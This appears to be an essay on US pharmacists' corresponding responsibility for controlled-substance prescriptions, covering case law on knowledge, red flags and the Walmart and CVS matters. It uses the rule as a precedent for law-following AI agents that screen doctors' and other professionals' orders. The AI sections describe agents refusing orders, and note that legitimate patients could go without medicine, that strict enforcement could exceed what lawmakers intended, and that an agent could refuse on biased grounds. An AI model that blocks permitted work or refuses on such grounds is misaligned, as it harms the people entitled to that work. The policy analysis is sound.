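# Pharmacists' corresponding responsibility as a precedent for AI agents that screen professional orders

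## Controlled-substance prescriptions and the proposal for law-following AI

In US drug law, corresponding responsibility is the pharmacist's share of the responsibility for proper prescribing and dispensing of controlled substances, which are the opioids, sedatives, stimulants and other drugs that federal law restricts because people can abuse them. A doctor who writes an improper prescription for such a drug is accountable for it. The pharmacist who fills it is also accountable in some circumstances, despite not having examined the patient and not being licensed to diagnose. This arrangement is more than fifty years old and may be relevant to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions rather than only answering questions. These agents now take instructions from doctors, lawyers and engineers, whose licences entitle them to give orders that a layperson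 could not.

### How a controlled drug reaches a patient

The Controlled Substances Act, which Congress passed in 1970, sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin, and doctors cannot prescribe them. The other four schedules contain medicines, with the strictest controls in Schedule II and the loosest in Schedule V. Oxycodone and fentanyl are in Schedule II, buprenorphine (a treatment for opioid addiction) is in Schedule III, and common sedatives such as diazepam are in Schedule IV.

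Scheduled drugs are regulated through what lawyers call a closed system. Making, distributing, dispensing or possessing one is a crime unless the law authorises it, so everyone who handles the drug needs their own authority. *Neumann's Pharmacy, L.L.C. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (Willett, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion about a small-town Louisiana pharmacy, explains that dispensing requires both a state licence and a federal registration. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can revoke the registration if it finds that continuing it would be against the public interest. The statute lists five factors to weigh, including the state licensing board's recommendation, any drug convictions and the applicant's record of complying with drug laws. The pharmacy holds the federal registration, while the pharmacist, who decides whether to fill a given prescription, holds only the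 state licence.

Prescribers have registrations too. Since June 2023, all prescribers except those who practise solely as veterinarians have had to meet a one-time training requirement to get or renew a registration, according to DEA's *Implementation of the Substance Use-Disorder Prevention That Promotes Opioid Recovery and Treatment* (2026).

Ordinarily, a doctor examines the patient, chooses a drug and issues a prescription. Federal regulations (21 CFR 1306) allow an "employee or agent" of the prescriber, typically a nurse or receptionist, to communicate it to the pharmacist. The pharmacist reviews it and either declines to fill it or fills it and hands the drug to the patient. Until 2018, according to the DEA, a pharmacy could deliver a prescribed controlled drug only to the person who would use it or to a research subject. Congress then allowed pharmacies to send certain injected or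 implanted addiction medicines to the treating practitioner, who now has 45 days to administer them to the patient named on the prescription.

Prescribers and pharmacists can both check a prescription monitoring database, a state's record of the controlled-substance prescriptions that pharmacies have dispensed to each patient. A pharmacist might see, for instance, that a patient filled a similar prescription across town last week. Federal law does not require pharmacists to check the database, though JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Limits DEA Use of Red Flags in Pharmacist Liability* describes checking as something the profession expects. Prescribers must check it in at least one setting. DEA and HHS's *Expansion of Buprenorphine Treatment via Telemedicine Encounter* (2025) requires them to review the patient's monitoring data before they prescribe addiction medicines by video or telephone. The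 database can reveal a pattern of prescriptions but cannot establish whether the patient's pain is real.

### The rule of 1971

The pharmacist's duty comes from a federal regulation, 21 CFR 1306.04(a), whose current text appears under *Purpose of issue of prescription* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules. A prescription for a controlled substance is effective only if an individual practitioner issues it for a legitimate medical purpose while acting in the usual course of professional practice. The prescriber is responsible for proper prescribing and dispensing, but "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription." An order issued outside both the usual course of professional treatment and legitimate and authorised research is not a prescription under the Controlled Substances Act, and a person who knowingly fills it is subject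 to drug-law penalties, as is the person who issued it.

A doctor's signature does not by itself make an order a valid prescription. Without a legitimate purpose, the order authorises nothing, even if every visible detail is correct. Because the system is closed, a pharmacist who fills such an order supplies a controlled drug without authority. How much the pharmacist must know is in dispute. Willett required knowledge that the prescription was invalid, whereas DEA had long treated "reason to know" as enough. In practice, the doubts begin with red flags, circumstances that should make a pharmacist suspicious, such as a dangerous combination of drugs.

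The eCFR dates the regulation to 24 April 1971, about six months after the Act and two years before the DEA was created. Regulators have amended the section several times. The latest amendment, which took effect in July 2026, changed paragraphs (c) and (d), on prescriptions for treating addiction. It did not change the pharmacist's duty in paragraph (a), where the sentence on corresponding responsibility has the same wording as in the 2002 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations.

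Before 1971 the main federal statute was the Harrison Narcotics Act of 1914, which was formally a tax law. People who dispensed narcotics had to register with the Bureau of Internal Revenue, pay a tax and keep records, according to Erowid's *The Harrison Narcotics Act (1914)*, a short summary on a drug-information website. Narcotic prescriptions had to be in writing and signed by a licensed practitioner. The Senate Finance Committee's *Oral Prescriptions for Certain Drugs*, a report from the early 1950s, describes a bill to allow oral prescriptions for the least addictive narcotics, provided the pharmacist wrote down everything a written prescription would have contained. These duties concern paperwork, whereas the 1971 rule also makes the pharmacist answerable for the purpose of the prescription.

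The test for doctors is older than the present regulation. The Harrison Act allowed distribution on a practitioner's written order "in the course of his professional practice only". Willett traces today's wording to that phrase, which the Supreme Court took to mean genuine medical practice carried on in good faith. What counts as genuine practice has since changed. Erowid notes that courts held under the Harrison Act that doctors could not prescribe narcotics to treat addiction, but paragraph (c) of the present regulation permits this for drugs in Schedules III to V. A pharmacist or machine judging whether an order is legitimate is therefore applying a standard that changes with medicine and the law.

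### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the lawyers O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse when the person instructing them wants something illegal. They have in mind agents that can do whatever a human expert can do at a computer, though they concede that a workable legal definition would have to be broader.

O'Keefe and colleagues start from the ordinary law of agency. A principal is the person or organisation whose instructions an agent carries out. A human agent owes the principal obedience only to lawful instructions, and an employee who commits a crime on the boss's orders is still liable for it. Agency law could therefore assume that agents had their own reasons to refuse unlawful orders. Software has no such reasons unless somebody builds them in. O'Keefe and colleagues call a loyal AI agent without them an "AI henchman".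 It obeys the law only when that serves the principal better than breaking it, much as a drug smuggler drives under the speed limit.

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, distinguish two kinds of case in which a law-following agent would refuse. The order itself may be illegal, or the order may be lawful but the means of carrying it out illegal. For example, a clinic may lawfully tell its agent to get a patient's medicine approved by the insurer today, but inventing a test result to speed up the approval would be illegal. "Law-following AI" refers both to agents designed this way and to the proposal that the law should require this design.

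Legal duties fall on persons, and an AI agent is not one, so strictly speaking there is at present no law for it to follow. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, admit that telling AIs to obey the law is for now a bit like telling cows to. They propose a category called the "legal actor", an entity that can take actions of its own and that bears legal duties, whether or not it has any rights. The reverse case already exists in law, since small children have rights and few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues argue for the new category with a thought experiment in which a knife can perceive that someone is about to use it for murder and can retract its blade. We blame the stabber and not an ordinary knife, but it would be reasonable to require this knife to retract. They acknowledge that the historical example of duties without rights is slavery, and they reject it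 as a model. Developers and users would remain accountable and would also have to make sure that their agents follow the law.

A harder objection is that many offences, like those that turn on a pharmacist acting "knowingly", depend on what the offender knew or intended, and it is controversial whether software knows anything. O'Keefe and colleagues offer several ways round this without choosing one. A court could treat an agent as knowing whatever information it was given for the task, or could use the agent's written reasoning as evidence. Lawmakers could also drop the mental element for AI agents and ask only whether the agent did the forbidden thing. The choice would matter a great deal in a clinic, because under the first approach an agent with a patient's whole chart open would "know" far more than most pharmacists do when they fill a prescription.

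O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to give priority to central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law rather than obey every law, and they allow that an agent might sometimes run a legal risk. They are most confident about regulating government use. Officials often have immunity from lawsuits, which makes punishment after the fact a weak check, so they want agencies to demonstrate that an agent is law-following before deploying it in sensitive work. For private users, they discuss options ranging from making developers disclose which laws their agents follow to requiring a regulator's approval in advance. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan have no strong view on how to regulate private users' agents, partly because prosecution and civil suits still work against private wrongdoers. Most agents that a medical practice, law firm or engineering company would use are in this private category.

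More than forty scholars attended the August 2025 workshop in Cambridge that produced the 2026 proceedings, and some of their criticisms apply especially to professional work. One is that legislators write many rules expecting patchy enforcement, so an agent that always applied them could make the law much stricter in practice than anyone intended. Another is that an agent could discriminate. O'Keefe and colleagues describe one that has picked up a crude association between men and violent crime and so refuses a man's request that it would have carried out for a woman. Participants also discussed how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers, users and the AI itself. Drug law has set out a division of responsibility between prescribers and pharmacists since 1971.

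*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) separates three uses of law in making AI systems behave well: as rules for them to follow, as a method for them to reason by, and as structures that designers can borrow. Using the pharmacist's duty as a pattern for AI agents would fit the third use, because the duty splits responsibility between the person who gives an order and the one who carries it out.

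### When the order comes from a licensed professional

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the danger with two stories, one about criminals whose agent extorts cryptocurrency from a teenager and one about a president who has military agents assassinate a rival. Both orders are obviously unlawful. Unlawful professional orders are rarely so easy to recognize. A professional order is an instruction that a licensed professional gives within the field where the licence confers authority, such as a doctor's prescription or an engineer's approval of a design. The licence gives the instruction an effect that the same words would not have from someone without one. Whether the order is lawful can depend on its purpose, which the wording may not reveal.

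A doctor might sign a prescription for a month's supply of oxycodone and tell an AI agent to send it to a pharmacy. This is routine medicine if the doctor has examined a patient in serious pain, but if the doctor is selling prescriptions for cash, the order is not legally a prescription. The drug, dose and signature can be identical in both cases.

The agent could defer to the doctor and send the prescription. Deference means carrying out a professional's order because of their licence or attestation, without examining the order's purpose. An attestation is a principal's formal statement that they hold a given authority or that an instruction is lawful. Here, the doctor might tick a box to confirm that the prescription has a legitimate medical purpose. Deference is quick and leaves medical judgement to the doctor, who is trained for it, but a doctor who sells prescriptions will tick the box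 as readily as an honest one.

The agent could instead share the responsibility, as a pharmacist does. It might check the order against the chart and the prescription-monitoring database, raise any concerns with the doctor, and decline to send the prescription if the answers did not resolve them. Some of the orders it stopped would be legitimate, and those patients would go without their medicine, at least for a while.

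The agent in this example is closer to the receptionist who phones in the prescription than to the pharmacist, and paragraph (a) gives the receptionist no corresponding responsibility. A pharmacist also still has a duty to check the order after the agent sends it. When an agent files a lawyer's documents or releases an engineer's design, there may be nobody after it with a comparable duty. Whether an agent should defer to the professional or share responsibility for the order may depend on who else is in a position to catch a bad one, and on how well pharmacists, who have had the duty for half a century, have told bad orders from good.

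## When a prescription is invalid and what the pharmacist must know

A pharmacist breaks the 1971 rule by filling a prescription they know is invalid. Courts have had to decide when a doctor's signed order does not count as a prescription, and how much the pharmacist must have understood about the order when filling it.

### Authority to prescribe

The simplest defect is that the prescriber had no authority to write the prescription. A state may have withdrawn the doctor's licence, the doctor's DEA registration may have expired, or the doctor may not exist. A pharmacist can usually look this up without judging the patient's treatment. For example, the two pharmacies in the DEA's 2012 Holiday CVS decision had filled numerous prescriptions from doctors who could not lawfully prescribe because they no longer held registrations.

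A pharmacist who fills such an order does not automatically breach this responsibility. In 2015, the DEA declined to adopt an administrative law judge's conclusion that pharmacists had violated their corresponding responsibility by filling prescriptions from a doctor whose registration had expired.

A prescriber's authority has become harder to look up as medicine has moved online. Under the Ryan Haight Act of 2008, a doctor must generally examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled substance over the internet. Congress named the Act after an 18-year-old who died of an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller he got from an online pharmacy on a prescription from a doctor who had never examined him in person. The DEA relaxed the requirement in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and extended the relaxation four times. Its permanent replacement, *Special Registrations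 for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), came out on 2 December 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The new rule lets clinicians with a special registration prescribe to patients they have never examined in person. The basic registration covers Schedules III to V. An advanced registration adds Schedule II and is open to seven specialties, including psychiatry, palliative care and oncology (Kuntz, 2026, *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule*). Clinicians also need a DEA telemedicine registration for each state where their patients are located, with some exemptions.

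Suppose a psychiatrist in Ohio prescribes a Schedule II stimulant to a patient in Kentucky whom she has met only by video. Once the transition period ends, she will ordinarily need the advanced registration and a Kentucky telemedicine registration, and she will have to comply with both states' laws. If she had examined the patient in person, the special registration rule would not apply. The validity of her prescription therefore depends partly on whether she examined the patient in person, which the pharmacist may have no way of knowing.

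From 1 January 2028, special registrants will have to add further elements to these prescriptions, and pharmacies will have to report data on them. Kuntz reports that the DEA expects to open applications by mid-June 2027, so the first prescriptions under the new registrations will probably reach pharmacies before the extra elements become mandatory, possibly months before.

The DEA had also proposed that special registrants check prescription monitoring databases nationwide, but dropped the idea as impracticable after reading 6,475 public comments and reviewing state law. Registrants must instead check the databases of the patient's state and their own, of any state that shares data with either, and of any other state where they believe, or have reason to believe, the patient could fill the prescription. This duty falls on the prescriber. The DEA has also dropped, at least for now, a proposed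 registration for telemedicine platforms, which leaves the authority with individual clinicians rather than the companies they work through.

### Whether the order is medicine

A fully licensed doctor can still write an order that does not legally count as a prescription. The U.S. Supreme Court established this in *United States v. Moore* (1975). The Court found that Congress wanted to leave doctors reasonable discretion in treating patients, but did not intend to spare them serious criminal penalties when they went beyond the limits of approved professional practice. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had taken the same view in 1973. In a passage repeated in *United States v. Rosen*, it explained that a licence gives no immunity by itself, and that the law exempts doctors because it expects them to prescribe within the bounds of their profession.

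Under the regulation, an effective prescription must be issued for a "legitimate medical purpose" and in the "usual course of professional practice". The first requirement is roughly about what the drug is for. The second is about how the doctor came to prescribe it, including whether they examined the patient, made a diagnosis, kept a record and followed up. Requiring both suggests that failing either one is enough to make a prescription invalid. The Fifth Circuit reads the law that way, as it confirmed in *United States v. Bobmanuel* (2024). The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, has described an unauthorised prescription as one that lacks a legitimate purpose *and* falls outside the usual course.

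I doubt that the difference decides many cases, because the evidence for one failing is usually evidence for the other.

The prosecution of Bernard Shelton, a Michigan internist, shows how the two overlap. According to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Shelton* (2026), he prescribed on average more than 150,000 dosage units of controlled substances a month for years. One patient spent nearly two hours at the clinic but only four minutes with Shelton, who talked about the patient's health for less than a minute. Shelton let patients ask for drugs by name, and he gave several of them a combination of opioid, benzodiazepine and sedative that the government's medical expert called "never appropriate". The expert concluded that no medical practice was going on at the clinic.

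A pharmacist would have seen the drug combinations on the prescriptions and could have checked the monitoring database to see which other doctors a patient had been visiting, but would not have seen the four-minute appointment or the falsified chart.

Federal officials cannot settle by decree what counts as legitimate medicine. Oregon's Death with Dignity Act allows doctors to prescribe a lethal dose to mentally competent, terminally ill patients who ask for one. The Congressional Research Service's *Physician-Assisted Suicide and the Controlled Substances Act* (2006) recounts that in 2001 Attorney General John Ashcroft issued an interpretive rule defining "legitimate medical purpose" to exclude assisted suicide. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006). According to a law review comment, *Attorney General Directive Prohibiting Use of Controlled Substances for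 Physician-Assisted Suicide Invalid* (2007), the Court held that the Controlled Substances Act does not authorise the Attorney General to determine what is legitimate medical practice or to prohibit medical acts that state law permits.

Shelton went further and argued that the Attorney General could not define the limits of a doctor's authority by regulation. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, but because Shelton had raised the point late, it asked only whether the trial court had made an obvious error. It noted that *Gonzales* had treated the regulation as a paraphrase of the statute. The regulation leaves what counts as good practice to be proved in the usual ways, such as by expert testimony about what doctors generally accept.

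Shelton also argued that any doctor sincerely trying to treat a patient acts with authority. His lawyer suggested that this rule would protect doctors who use drugs in unconventional ways. The court thought Supreme Court precedent ruled it out because the regulation sets objective criteria. A pharmacist therefore has no federal list of approved treatments to consult and cannot rely on the doctor's sincerity alone. The standard is what the profession accepts, and an unusual prescription may still meet it.

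### Mistakes and conscience

Pharmacists also stop prescriptions for reasons unrelated to corresponding responsibility. A doctor may write ten times the intended dose, or forget that the patient takes another medicine. The pharmacist calls the doctor, who corrects the mistake, and nobody doubts that the order was genuine or that the doctor was practising medicine. A pharmacist may also decline to dispense emergency contraception because they object to taking part on religious grounds, even though the prescription is valid and correct.

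The same detail can raise questions about both a prescription's safety and its purpose. Opioids and benzodiazepines taken together can dangerously depress the body's functions, so a pharmacist would query the combination even from a reputable doctor. The Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Otuonye* (2026) describes testimony at the trial of Ebube Otuonye, a Kansas pharmacist. Other pharmacists said that such combinations, along with the doses and quantities, should have alerted him that a local doctor's prescriptions had no legitimate purpose. To deal with the safety question, a pharmacist needs to know whether the doctor has considered the risk, but the answer doesn't establish whether the doctor is treating anyone.

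### What a phone call can settle

When a prescription looks doubtful, the pharmacist can phone the prescriber, which works well against forgery if the number is right. Hasna Iwas, who owned a pharmacy near Detroit, filled nearly 1,300 forged prescriptions between 2013 and 2018. Some were in the names of people who were dead or in prison, and thirteen of the supposed patients shared the address of an apparently abandoned house. Iwas testified that she verified prescriptions by calling the number printed on them. In *United States v. Hasna Bashir Iwas* (2025), the Sixth Circuit remarked that this "defies logic", since a forger can supply a false number too. Her own computer system held correct numbers for several of the doctors, and calling those would presumably have revealed that the prescriptions were fake.

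Iwas also filled prescriptions from Otis Crawford, a real doctor who prescribed for patients he had never examined. A call to Crawford's correct number would have reached the man who wrote the prescriptions, and he had every reason to confirm them. Such a call establishes that the order is authentic, but if the pharmacist doubts the doctor, it relies on the word of the person in doubt.

In *United States v. Hayes* (1979), Timothy Hayes, a Texas pharmacist, argued to the Fifth Circuit that the rule gave him a duty he could not carry out. He said he could only check with the doctor, because he had neither the training nor the licence to examine the patient. The court answered that he could always decline to fill the prescription. A doctor's confirmation is evidence that the pharmacist did not know anything was wrong, but it is "not an insurance policy" if a jury concludes that he knew anyway.

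Hayes's case offers little help in judging prescriptions from a doctor who sees patients, keeps charts and prescribes too much, because the prescriptions Hayes filled were obviously bogus. A huge number came from a single doctor, an alcoholic who moved from one temporary lodging to another. In one month, one customer brought in 101 prescriptions for Dilaudid, a narcotic similar to morphine, and 137 for the stimulant Preludin, and paid more than $20,000 for them. Hayes kept a supply of the doctor's blank forms and gave them to customers to have filled out and signed. The Fifth Circuit observed that a pharmacist could recognise these prescriptions as bogus without knowing any medical science.

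### Knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reason to know

The regulation penalises a person "knowingly filling" an invalid prescription, so much depends on what "knowingly" covers. A pharmacist might keep receiving the same high-dose opioid prescription from the same doctor. If a customer tells her that the doctor sells them for cash, and she believes it, she knows. If she strongly suspects as much and avoids opening the monitoring database because she would rather not find out, she is deliberately ignorant. If she is overworked and never notices a pattern that any competent colleague would have spotted, she is careless, because she had reason to know but did not know.

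Criminal courts treat deliberate ignorance, but not carelessness, as a form of knowledge. The jury in the Iwas case could find that she knew the prescriptions were illegitimate if she was aware of a high probability that they were and deliberately closed her eyes to it. The judge told them that carelessness, negligence or foolishness would not be enough. Iwas claimed she had been too busy to notice the warning signs. The Sixth Circuit cited contrary evidence, including a database report she had run on the woman who brought in the forgeries. The recorded reason for running the report was that the patient was paying cash despite being insured. Iwas went on accepting thousands of dollars in cash from her.

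The Fifth Circuit upheld a similar jury instruction in the case of Sokari Bobmanuel, a Texas pharmacy owner, because the evidence suggested that she was aware of a high probability of illegal dispensing and had deliberately avoided learning of it. Both requirements concern the pharmacist's actual state of mind, which juries usually have to infer from circumstances.

The DEA went further when deciding whether pharmacies should keep their registrations. DEA's *Gulf Med Pharmacy; Decision and Order* (2021) repeats the agency's long-standing position that a pharmacist may not fill a prescription when she "either knows or has reason to know" that it has no legitimate medical purpose. In *DEA imposes new responsibility to document resolution of "red flags"*, a column for pharmacists, Brushwood describes this as what regulators mean by "knowingly". On that reading, a pharmacist who had reason to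 know but was too overworked to notice is in breach.

The regulation uses the word "knowingly" and does not mention reason to know, which is a problem for the DEA's version of the test. Still, the DEA's version has some merit. A registration case determines whether a business can be trusted with dangerous drugs, and an inattentive pharmacy may do as much damage as a crooked one. A test of actual knowledge also gives a pharmacist who looks less carefully a better defence, at least until the failure to look becomes deliberate.

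Willett's 2026 opinion in the Neumann's Pharmacy case rejected the DEA's reading. A legal memo on the Fifth Circuit's decision, *Fifth Circuit Rejects DEAs Longstanding Interpretation* (2026), notes that the prescription must also have been "invalid when issued", so the DEA has to show that the doctor issued it outside the usual course of professional practice. Proof that a prescription looked suspicious and that the pharmacist filled it without asking is not enough, because some suspicious prescriptions are genuine. Appeals courts outside the Fifth Circuit do not have to follow the ruling.

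### *Ruan* and its use in pharmacists' cases

In criminal cases, the leading authority on knowledge is now *Ruan v. United States* (2022), in which the Supreme Court considered the convictions of two doctors. The federal drug statute makes it a crime, "except as authorized", to distribute a controlled substance knowingly or intentionally. Doctors knowingly distribute such drugs every day, so the Court had to decide whether convicting them also requires proof that they knew they lacked authority, a question on which the appeals courts had disagreed. Law Week Colorado's *Proof of Intent Required to Convict Doctors Under CSA, Supreme Court Rules* quotes the majority's holding that, once a defendant produces evidence of being authorised to dispense controlled substances, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knew, or intended, that the conduct was unauthorised.

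Prosecutors can still prove this indirectly. The less reasonable a doctor's claimed beliefs are by professional standards, the more readily a jury may conclude that the doctor did not hold them. Dineen Gillespie, in *Ruan v. United States*, calls the decision narrow but important, and later cases support that description. Kahn, the other doctor in the case, won a new trial and was then found guilty on seventeen of twenty-one charges, according to the Tenth Circuit (2026).

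Courts have applied *Ruan* to pharmacists, with mixed results. Otuonye's lawyers later argued that the jury instruction at his trial allowed a distribution conviction without proof that he knew he was acting without authority. A federal district court in Kansas vacated his two distribution convictions in 2023 because his trial lawyer had failed to object to the instruction. The government did not appeal that ruling, so the Tenth Circuit left it in place in April 2026 when it upheld his separate convictions for healthcare fraud.

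Iwas and Bobmanuel both relied on *Ruan* and lost. In Iwas's case, the Sixth Circuit applied the *Ruan* standard and found that the jury instructions, taken as a whole, had required knowledge. In Bobmanuel's, the Fifth Circuit held that *Ruan* had not changed its test for when a prescription is unauthorised. Neither opinion is a strong precedent, because both are unpublished and neither pharmacist had properly raised the *Ruan* objection at trial, so the judges looked only for obvious error. Still, neither court treated pharmacists as outside the rule, and in *Shelton* the Sixth Circuit cited the Iwas decision as an example of the same principle.

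The standard is harder to apply to pharmacists than to doctors, because doctors know whether they examined the patient, while pharmacists must know something about another person's conduct and usually have to infer it. The Sixth Circuit read the instructions in Iwas's case as requiring that the prescriber's conduct make the prescription itself illegitimate. It left open whether a pharmacist commits a crime by ignoring pharmacy standards while filling an otherwise legitimate prescription.

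### The Walmart counts

A civil case against Walmart raised a version of that question, and another about companies where one employee knows something that another does not. The government sued in December 2020 and amended its complaint in 2022. Law360's *DOJ Overhauls Walmart Opioid Suit After High Court Decree* reported that the Justice Department was trying to salvage the suit after *Ruan*. Walmart asked the court to dismiss three of the four counts, leaving Count I unchallenged. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware ruled on that request in March 2024, in *United States v. Walmart Inc* (2024). At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation.

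The judge dismissed Count IV, which concerned Walmart's former role as wholesaler to its own pharmacies. The government alleged that between 2013 and 2017 the company had failed to report suspicious orders, those of unusual size, pattern or frequency. The statute penalised failures to make reports that the Act itself required, but during those years only a regulation required reports of suspicious orders. Congress added the duty to the Act in 2018, which would have been pointless if the Act had already contained it.

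In Count III, the government argued that Walmart's pharmacists had failed to identify red flags, resolve them and document the resolution, and had therefore violated a separate regulation requiring them to act in the usual course of pharmacy practice. The judge dismissed this count too, because the statute imposes civil penalties for dispensing a controlled substance *without* a prescription. The separate regulation governs how a pharmacist fills a prescription, so it applies only when there is one. A pharmacist who resolves a red flag, fills a valid prescription and forgets to document the resolution may have violated that regulation, but has not dispensed without a prescription.

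The same logic explains why breaching corresponding responsibility does carry penalties. Under the 1971 rule an invalid order is not a prescription, so a pharmacist who knowingly fills one has dispensed without a prescription. Walmart conceded this point. The dismissal of Count III therefore concerned which breaches Congress had made subject to civil penalties. The judge did not decide whether Walmart's pharmacists had neglected red flags, or whether such neglect could matter in another proceeding.

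Count II survived. It alleged that Walmart had filled prescriptions that one or more members of its compliance team knew were invalid, but that the pharmacists at the counter did not. According to DEA's *Walmart Agrees to Pay $50 Million for Illegally Filling Unlawful Opioid Prescriptions* (2026), Walmart pharmacists sent the compliance team thousands of forms reporting prescriptions they had refused to fill. The team allegedly learned from these forms that certain doctors were running "pill mills", clinics that sell prescriptions, and Walmart's pharmacies kept filling those doctors' prescriptions.

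Walmart replied that, under ordinary agency law, the same person must have the knowledge and perform the act. It cited a legal commentary under which a company is not affected by what an employee knows if that employee takes no part in the transaction. The government cited a 2003 appeals decision about false certifications to a federal department. The court in that case worried that a rule like Walmart's would lead companies to set up separate offices where staff would sign certificates without knowing the facts.

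The District Court for the District of Delaware decided the point by relying on *Browning v. Fidelity Trust Co.* (1918), which neither side had cited. In that case, a trust company could release mortgaged land only if it knew of no default on the interest payments. A teller in its banking department knew of a default, but its trust department did not and released the land. The appeals court held that the company could not escape liability just because the department that released the land was unaware of the default. Because *Browning* was binding precedent in Delaware, a compliance officer's knowledge could count as Walmart's even when the pharmacist who filled the prescription lacked that knowledge.

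Pooling knowledge in this way makes the company liable, but not the unknowing pharmacist. The court in *Browning* also refused to combine knowledge and action this way to prove gross negligence or bad faith, and the Delaware judge accepted that the method might not work for offences that require recklessness or wilfulness. It worked here because the pharmacy regulation requires only knowledge. The judge did not have to decide whether a company "knows" something when several employees each know part of it and none understands the whole. That question may matter more for an AI agent with access to a whole organisation's records.

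Walmart also argued that knowing a doctor is corrupt is different from knowing that a particular prescription is invalid, and that its compliance team had never known the latter. The judge replied in a footnote that it was enough, for the time being, that invalid prescriptions from named doctors kept arriving and that team members allegedly knew the doctors were writing them. That plausibly implied knowledge or wilful blindness. The inference would have been easier to contest at trial, since a doctor who sells prescriptions may also treat some patients properly.

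*Browning* is also in tension with the cases on individual pharmacists. The teller's knowledge was sufficient partly because it should have prompted the company to inquire, and an inquiry would have revealed the default. This reasoning is close to the "reason to know" standard that Willett later rejected for pharmacists. A company might therefore be held liable under a looser knowledge standard than an individual pharmacist.

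Business groups objected to the whole approach. In a brief filed jointly with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Retail Federation, the legal foundation WLF (2022) complained that, in the original complaint, the government wanted billions of dollars without proving that any employee whose conduct was at issue knew of wrongdoing. Count II as amended partly meets this objection because it requires someone on the compliance team to know. It also removes an incentive to withhold warnings. If only the pharmacist's knowledge counted, a chain that was warned about a doctor would be safer not telling its other pharmacists.

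No appeals court reviewed the ruling on Count II before Walmart settled in August 2026, with no determination of liability.

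## How pharmacists notice, resolve and record red flags

Pharmacists rarely have direct proof that a doctor is selling prescriptions. They usually have to infer it from details such as where the customer lives, which drugs the doctor prescribed together and how the customer wants to pay. The DEA calls such details red flags. The standard definition comes from the agency's decision in *Holiday CVS, L.L.C.* (2012), which describes a red flag as a circumstance that "does or should raise a reasonable suspicion" about whether a prescription is valid. *Identifying and Resolving Red Flags* (Gilbert and Houck, 2022) quotes the rule that the agency attached to this definition, which is that a pharmacist may not dispense the drug without first taking steps to resolve the red flag and ensure that the prescription is valid.

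Because of the words "or should", a warning sign counts as a red flag even if the pharmacist missed it. The definition therefore fits the "reason to know" test, which the DEA applied for years and Willett rejected in 2026.

### Two CVS stores in Florida

In 2010, Florida barred doctors from dispensing more than a 72-hour supply of oxycodone, or any other Schedule II narcotic, directly to a patient paying by cash, cheque or credit card. Patients without insurance then had to take a paper prescription to a pharmacy. The DEA thought any pharmacy chain should have foreseen that the pill mills' customers would turn to pharmacies. Some of them went to two CVS stores in Sanford, a little under 30 miles from Orlando.

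The DEA's first complaint was that the stores had filled prescriptions from doctors who had lost their authority to prescribe. Dr Anthony Wicks's registration expired on 31 May 2011, and by mid-July the stores had filled 55 more of his oxycodone prescriptions. The DEA's order revoking Dr Ronald Lynch's registration took effect in January 2011, and the stores filled 45 of his prescriptions after that, some as late as September. CVS said its pharmacists relied on a company database that received the government's data after a delay. The DEA replied that the updates were weekly. A short delay might excuse some of the Wicks prescriptions but not months of Lynch's, which the DEA considered enough on their own to make a case for revocation.

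The second complaint concerned doctors who were still registered. On 11 August 2010, one of the stores filled oxycodone prescriptions that a single doctor in West Palm Beach had written for six people from Kentucky. All six paid cash. Three lived in the same small town, and two of those had the same surname and street address. The South Florida doctors in the case typically had offices at least 200 miles from Sanford, with many pharmacies in between.

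The government's expert, pharmacy professor Paul Doering, accepted that the oxycodone doses were within therapeutic limits. But he was troubled by the combination of circumstances, and by seeing the same drug prescribed in the same large quantities to one patient after another, when patients differ in size and in how ill they are. He testified that he could imagine no explanation that would have allowed a pharmacist to fill some of these prescriptions. The DEA agreed that the red flags on those prescriptions were impossible to resolve.

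CVS objected that the government had picked out about fifty prescriptions from more than 25,000 for Doering to assess, that he had not looked at the paper originals, and that no earlier decision or guidance recognised "unresolvable" red flags. The DEA answered that nothing written on the originals could have changed his opinion. It also cited the ruling in *Hayes* that a doctor's confirmation doesn't necessarily protect the pharmacist. *Hayes* doesn't go as far as the DEA needed, since a false confirmation is only one way an inquiry can fail. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for six people from Kentucky to bring oxycodone prescriptions from the same distant doctor to Sanford on the same day.

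Calling a red flag unresolvable also makes the government's case easier to prove. The administrative law judge had required the government to show that the store dispensed a controlled substance, that a pharmacist recognised or should have recognised a red flag, and that nobody conclusively resolved it before the drug was dispensed. If no inquiry could have resolved the flag, the government does not have to find out what inquiries the pharmacist made.

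The pharmacists' own statements also counted against the stores. One pharmacist in charge told investigators that she set a limit each morning on how many oxycodone prescriptions to fill. Once the store reached the limit, staff told customers the drug was out of stock, even when it wasn't, because she wanted to keep some for her "real pain patients". Asked why she filled prescriptions for the others, she said she had no training in diagnosis and ought to be able to trust a licensed doctor. She replied "I know" when an investigator suggested that unemployed customers who paid hundreds of dollars in cash might be selling their pills.

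She had noticed the warning signs and sorted her customers by them, but she still deferred to the doctor because the doctor was licensed.

### Why each sign is suspicious

The DEA had already described signs like these in *East Main Street Pharmacy* (2010), where it pointed to long journeys by patients, doses not tailored to the individual patient, suspicious drug combinations, early refills and other pharmacies' refusals to fill the same prescriptions. Two years later, it used that decision against CVS as evidence that the signs were already public knowledge.

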